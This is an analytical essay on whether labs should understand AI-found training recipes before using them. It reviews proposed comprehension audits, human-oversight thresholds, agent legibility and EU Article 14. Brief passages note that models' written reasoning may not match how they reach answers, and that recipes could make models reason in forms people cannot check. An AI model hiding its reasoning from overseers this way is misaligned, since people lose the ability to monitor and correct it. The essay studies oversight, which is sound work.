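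Whether batch normalization had a tested mechanism depends on how strict the test has to be. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that steadier inputs would keep sigmoid units away from the flat ends of their curve, so deep networks could use them again. Inception did then train with sigmoid units, and an examiner in 2015 might have accepted this as a successful prediction. But any explanation in which normalization keeps values moderate predicts the same result. The noise experiment of 2018 was a better test because the rival explanations predicted different outcomes. A rule requiring a tested mechanism has to require this kind of test, or false explanations will pass.

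Szegedy and colleagues gave a range of factors for residual scaling instead of the factor used in each network. They reported that scaling "seemed to stabilize the training" of very wide networks, but gave no figures for training with and without it. They also expected the idea to help residual networks in general, but did not test this.

The Facebook researchers who used warmup for large batches trained each version five times and found the batch size above which accuracy fell even with warmup. The Transformer paper gave a formula and set the number of warmup steps to 4,000, but reported no comparison. Warmup therefore meets three of the demands for evidence and description in the first paper and only one in the second, a difference that reflects the care taken in each paper more than the trick itself.

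All the inventors could probably have explained their designs in person, since they had written the code or worked closely with the people who did. But Ioffe and Szegedy would have fluently described a mechanism that later failed when it was tested. An oral explanation is good evidence that someone knows what a design does and why they tried it, but weak evidence that they are right about why it works.

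A lab that required a tested mechanism before using a method would have waited about three years for batch normalization, seven for warmup and ten for residual scaling. The rule might have shortened some of these delays by giving people a reason to test sooner. They could have run the noise experiment on batch normalization in 2015, but the looped-network experiments that tested residual scaling relied on a theory that nobody had in 2016.

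Requiring tests of the conditions in which a method works would have been more worthwhile. Ioffe and Szegedy could have checked batch normalization at batch sizes of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with three seeds each, in 15 runs of a small image network. Those runs would probably have shown the rise in error at small batch sizes years before many users ran into it.

### How a comprehension audit works

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a procedure for enforcing the demand for a responsible person. Auditors question the people behind a piece of AI research to find out whether they understand it, and the lab has to stop using the work if they don't.

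The auditors sample contributions. A contribution is a piece of work that changes the lab's products or beliefs and that a person or team is accountable for. It could be a new dataset, a finished experiment or a change to a training recipe, and it may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for all of it, however much an AI system did.

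Auditors choose some contributions because they are important or because people seem to have reviewed them poorly, and ideally choose others at random. If a share f of all contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 10 percent, 22 audits have a 90 percent chance of finding a failure. If f is 25 percent, nine are enough. The method is meant to detect a general loss of understanding and is much worse at finding one bad design. If a lab adopts 300 changes and there is one that nobody understands, 22 random audits have only a 7 percent chance of including it.

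An audit then goes through these steps:

1. The auditors study the code, experiments and records without telling the team. They can drop a contribution at this point if they see good evidence that people understand it, unless they selected it at random.
2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to cram. The lab proposes who attends, and the auditors can add anyone who did a substantial part of the work.
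3. They question the team for up to about 90 minutes. The team may use software to find and display files, but not to analyze them or produce answers. For every important aspect, at least one person has to know the answer.
4. They give a grade of pass, conditional pass or failure, based on what the team understood when it approved the work.

The depth they expect depends on the subject:

| Required depth | Subjects |
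|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design; how the code behaves; how the team carried out the work |
| Familiarity | Main findings; analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour, only as far as the industry generally understands them |

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases. In one, a team has built a program, mostly written by agents, that trains many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one on to other teams. The team leader says the program ignores runs that stop early. An auditor asks to see where the code does this and finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the finished runs. A broken run could therefore win, and nobody knows whether one has. The team fails, even though it answered every general question about the design well and a person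 had reviewed every code change.

In the other case, a benchmark score swings by six points. The engineer repeats the test with a new seed, gets a normal result and reports that one. When questioned, the engineer lists plausible causes but admits having no good reason to discard the first run. The team passes, with advice to be more careful, because Bodkin and colleagues grade understanding and not scientific judgement. A team could understand its recipe and still have chosen it because of a lucky score, so a lab can't use these audits as a substitute for ablations on fresh runs.

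After a failure, the lab must pause development of the contribution and the release of anything that depends on it, including versions for internal use. A senior manager becomes responsible for fixing the problem by a deadline. The team can appeal, but the restrictions normally stay in force until the appeal succeeds or the auditors verify the repair. A unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything, and the lab must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Individuals aren't punished, because punishment would give them a reason to hide what they don't know.

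Nobody has yet tried such an audit at a leading lab. To show that the problem is real, Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in 2,135 public software projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46 percent for the rest. Over roughly the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. The same number of comments spread over 2.8 times as much code would lower the rate to about 35 percent, so reviewers may be working as hard as before but have far more to read.

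### The exemption for model behaviour

The weakest of the three standards matters most for unexplained tricks. If an agent adds a gate to a feed-forward layer, this standard requires the team to know what the gate does, why they tried it and what the tests showed. They don't have to know why the gate improves the model unless people in the industry generally know.

The history of human tricks strongly supports this exemption. None of the eight methods compared earlier, from weight decay to Muon, had a tested mechanism when people adopted it, and gated layers and Muon still don't. A stricter rule would have blocked or delayed all of them. It might also push teams to invent explanations, and agents can already write convincing ones for mechanisms that do very little.

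One problem is that the benchmark can fall. Six of those eight methods now have an at least partly tested mechanism. If labs adopted another 92 methods that nobody could explain, the share of methods with such a mechanism would fall from 75 percent to 6 percent, but a team that knew as little as everyone else would still pass. Pass rates wouldn't reveal the decline, because the standard would fall along with understanding. Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to revise the thresholds in light of experience, which could lower the standard faster if more and more teams struggle to meet them.

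Even if no one in the industry could say why a recipe works, the team would still have to explain its code and design under the fixed requirements. But it is unclear how much the team must explain about training tricks. Under the detailed grading rules, contributors should explain why their code works. For warmup, this could mean explaining how the program raises the learning rate, which is easy, or why raising it gradually helps, which took years to work out. The exemption for root causes of model behaviour suggests the first reading, but auditors could reasonably disagree.

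Common beliefs in the industry can also be wrong. A team that explained batch normalization by internal covariate shift would have met the usual standard of understanding for years after 2018, when evidence against that explanation was published. It would be better to compare a team's answers with the best published evidence, and to keep the standard from falling below its level on a fixed date. Auditors could also count the methods in each recipe that nobody can explain, so that they would notice an increase even if every team passed.

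Using tricks without understanding them was also less risky in the past, partly because AI systems were weaker and recipes changed more slowly. If batch normalization had an unknown side effect, it typically made an image or video model less accurate, and researchers had years to find it. A side effect in a system that runs research or has access to company computers could do more damage, and an agent might build the next recipe on top of it within days. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that faster progress could raise the stakes of each research decision.

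This is a good reason to require more than labs required in 2015, but not necessarily an explanation of every gain. A powerful model isn't obviously more dangerous than a weak one because nobody knows why gated layers lower the loss, but it might be if nobody knows what else a new method changes. A lab can test for side effects without knowing why the method helps, although an explanation would help it decide where to look.

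### Other objections to the audits

Bodkin and colleagues answer eight objections, but none is about a falling benchmark. The exemption is their answer to the most basic objection, that nobody can explain deep learning models well enough to pass.

Bodkin and colleagues take seriously the risk that auditors will be lenient with a lab that pays them or controls their access. They suggest separate oversight of the auditors and, as the strongest protection, mandatory audits by someone the lab did not choose. Competition may also lead labs to weaken the audits gradually. Bodkin and colleagues reply that managers have their own reasons to want staff who understand the work, but concede that rules binding all competitors would protect the audits best. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing what the staff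 understand.

Three objections concern the meeting itself. Auditors might ask shallow questions, so they need expert knowledge and extended access to the lab. Teams might cram or secretly use AI, which is why the notice is short and auditors can depart from their prepared questions. Engineers might become scapegoats for systems they can't control. Making the whole team responsible and banning reprisals should help, but a team may still suffer informally if its failed audit delays a major release.

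One objection is that researchers would resent the extra process. The reply is that labs are already adopting more process because of new laws and security threats. This shows that labs can adapt, but not that these particular audits are worth the trouble.

The last objection is that AI systems could review the work instead of people. Bodkin and colleagues respond that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues more generally that confirming AI systems are reliable requires a check that does not depend entirely on those systems, which for now means people who understand the subject. This is a convincing reason for people to make the final decision. Agents could still do most of the searching for errors, especially if they are better at it, with people checking a sample of their work.

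### A minimum level of human understanding

Bodkin and colleagues build on a proposal by Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least that a person must understand about a task to oversee an AI system doing it. The person needs three abilities:

- verification, which means finding errors behind a plausible answer;
- reconstruction, which means working out the reasoning again under time pressure;
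- boundary awareness, which means recognizing when to stop and ask for help.

Strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. If the pass mark for each were 5 out of 10, someone with scores of 9, 9 and 2 would fail despite averaging 6.7. Lin and colleagues give no such numbers and leave the details to each field. For software, they suggest planting a bug and asking the engineer to find it without AI. Rahimi and Recht's rounding error would make a good test for people who train networks. An examiner could set Adam's β₂ to exactly 1 and ask why training fails. Anyone who understands the formula for v should be able to work it out, even without knowing why Adam suits Transformers.

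Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. While an AI system works well, people can approve its output without understanding it, and this weakness shows only when something unusual happens. The argument is plausible, but Lin and colleagues have not measured the point at which oversight collapses, and they call for experiments on which abilities people lose. Bodkin and colleagues cite some evidence for the general worry. In randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding bugs.

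The proposal also requires employers to give anyone they hold responsible for an AI system's work the time and training to understand it. If that isn't possible, the employer should redesign the work, narrow the person's role or make someone else responsible. Lin and colleagues answer the complaint that this slows things down by saying that short exercises during normal work are often enough, such as asking people to state their assumptions before they see the AI system's answer. They also warn that people will treat these exercises as a formality if their employer rewards only speed.

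### The Singapore Consensus and the EU AI Act

A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes a principle of legibility for AI agents, which says that people should be able to understand an agent's plans, its choice of tools and the steps in its reasoning. The report distinguishes legibility from auditability, which requires only that someone can reconstruct what the agent did. A complete log of 10,000 training runs would make a research agent auditable, but the agent would be legible only if people also had a readable account of why it chose those runs.

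This principle would help people understand how an agent searches for training recipes, but it would not require anyone to know why the winning recipe works. The readable account of the search may also be wrong. The report cites research in which models' written reasoning did not always match how they reached their answers.

The main report comes closer to addressing the design process. It warns that developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, so the people in charge may struggle to understand the supervision itself. Its research priorities include measuring how far AI research has been automated and telling outside authorities about powerful systems that companies use internally. These goals for researchers don't bind any company.

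Article 14 of the EU AI Act is law, but it covers less of the problem. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some that identify people from a distance. According to the European Commission's official online text, *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee these systems while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of it, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

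A company could satisfy these requirements with a system whose training recipe nobody understood, as long as its users knew what the system could and could not do. This is reasonable for a law about the use of products, since a hospital or police officer doesn't need to know about learning-rate warmup. But it leaves a gap inside the labs that train the models, where AI-found recipes are most likely to matter first.

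| Standard | Description | Evidence | Scope | Mechanism | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audits | Yes, in depth | The team must know its results and how it got them | Known failures and unusual cases | Only to the industry's level | The design process |
| Cognitive Integrity Threshold | Enough to reconstruct the reasoning | Ability to check results | Yes | How the parts of the task fit together, not why a network learns | Any responsible work done with AI, including design |
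| Singapore legibility principle | Yes, of the agent's decisions | No | No | No | Agents in operation, including research agents |
| Article 14 | Enough to interpret the output | No | Yes | No | High-risk systems in use |

None of the four requires a tested explanation of how a training method works or calls for new training runs, although new runs would often be the easiest way to find out whether an AI-found change has any effect. The four are mostly about whether people can understand and control AI systems, and a lab would have to combine them with ordinary experimental standards.

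### What the demands cost

The table below gives rough estimates of the work needed for one design in a small model. The run counts are illustrative and based on an effect large enough to detect with eight seeds. Very small effects would need many times more runs.

| Demand | Example of the work | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible description | A few hours of writing, much of which an agent can do | Almost none |
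| Ablations on fresh runs | 16 runs: eight with the design and eight without | Hours or days |
| Tested scope | 90 runs: with and without the design, at five batch sizes and three model sizes, with three seeds each | Days or weeks, mostly for the largest models |
| Person who can explain it | About 45 hours for auditors and 7 for staff | Scheduling, and a pause after a failure |
| Tested mechanism | 32 runs for each suspected cause | Finding the right cause, which took years for human tricks |
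| Full theory | Unknown | Nobody has one yet |

The figures for staff time come from a pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose, in which two auditors would carry out 22 audits in three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that this would take the auditors about 1,000 hours and the lab 150, not counting training and setting up access. Most of the lab's time would go to meetings, which take four people 90 minutes each in every audit. If a lab adopted 300 recipe changes a year and every audit took the same number of hours, it would need about seven full-time auditors and one full-time employee of its own. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing could afford this, but it might not find seven independent people with enough expertise.

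People would struggle to audit everything that agents produce. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that wrote 100 research papers in 228 hours. In that time, the two auditors in the pilot would finish about three audits. Kong and colleagues also find that AI systems produce plausible research faster than the systems can verify it, and they want people to remain responsible for judgement and interpretation. Labs can keep the auditing manageable by applying the most time-consuming requirements only to work they intend to use. If an agent tries 700 changes and keeps 20, the lab has to check only those 20, though it still needs a record of the other 680 to judge how much luck was involved.

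The pilot's results may also be hard to interpret. If the auditors find few gaps, the staff may understand their work well or the audits may be poor at finding gaps, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot could not show which. Planting a few errors, as Lin and colleagues suggest for software engineers, would help. If a team hasn't noticed a flaw planted in its code, an auditor who questions the team about that code should discover this.

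### Raising the demands with the stakes

All these burdens are easier to justify when more depends on the result. Article 14 says that oversight should match a system's risks, independence and context. The Singapore companion report says much the same about agents, and adds that people should intervene more where an action is hard to reverse. Rahimi made a simpler version of the argument in 2017, when he said that alchemy was acceptable for photo-sharing services.

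For a small experiment, a reproducible description is probably enough. Before using an AI-found design in an ordinary product, a company should also have new ablations and tests of the conditions under which the design works. For the most capable models, it would be reasonable to add a comprehension audit and tests of whether the design changes the model's behaviour in ways that the loss doesn't measure. This approach requires more evidence when an explanation is missing, as with drugs whose mechanism is unknown.

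Matching the required understanding to the stakes is difficult because nobody knows the stakes when a design is new. Muon, for example, was first used in a speed contest for small models and later to train some of the largest. So labs have to check a design again each time they use it for something more consequential. The requirement is also most burdensome for the largest training runs, where competition is fiercest. A lab that waits while its rivals don't may lose its lead without making the world any safer, which is an argument for common rules rather than for having none.

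Requiring a tested mechanism for every part of the largest models would currently stop their development, because nobody has one for gated layers or Muon. Some people would welcome that, but it would be clearer to argue directly for a pause in AI development. A narrower rule could apply to designs that make a model harder for people to check, such as a recipe that makes it reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Such a recipe could pass both fresh ablations and a comprehension audit, so before using it, a lab should have to show that it has another way to detect what the written reasoning used to reveal.
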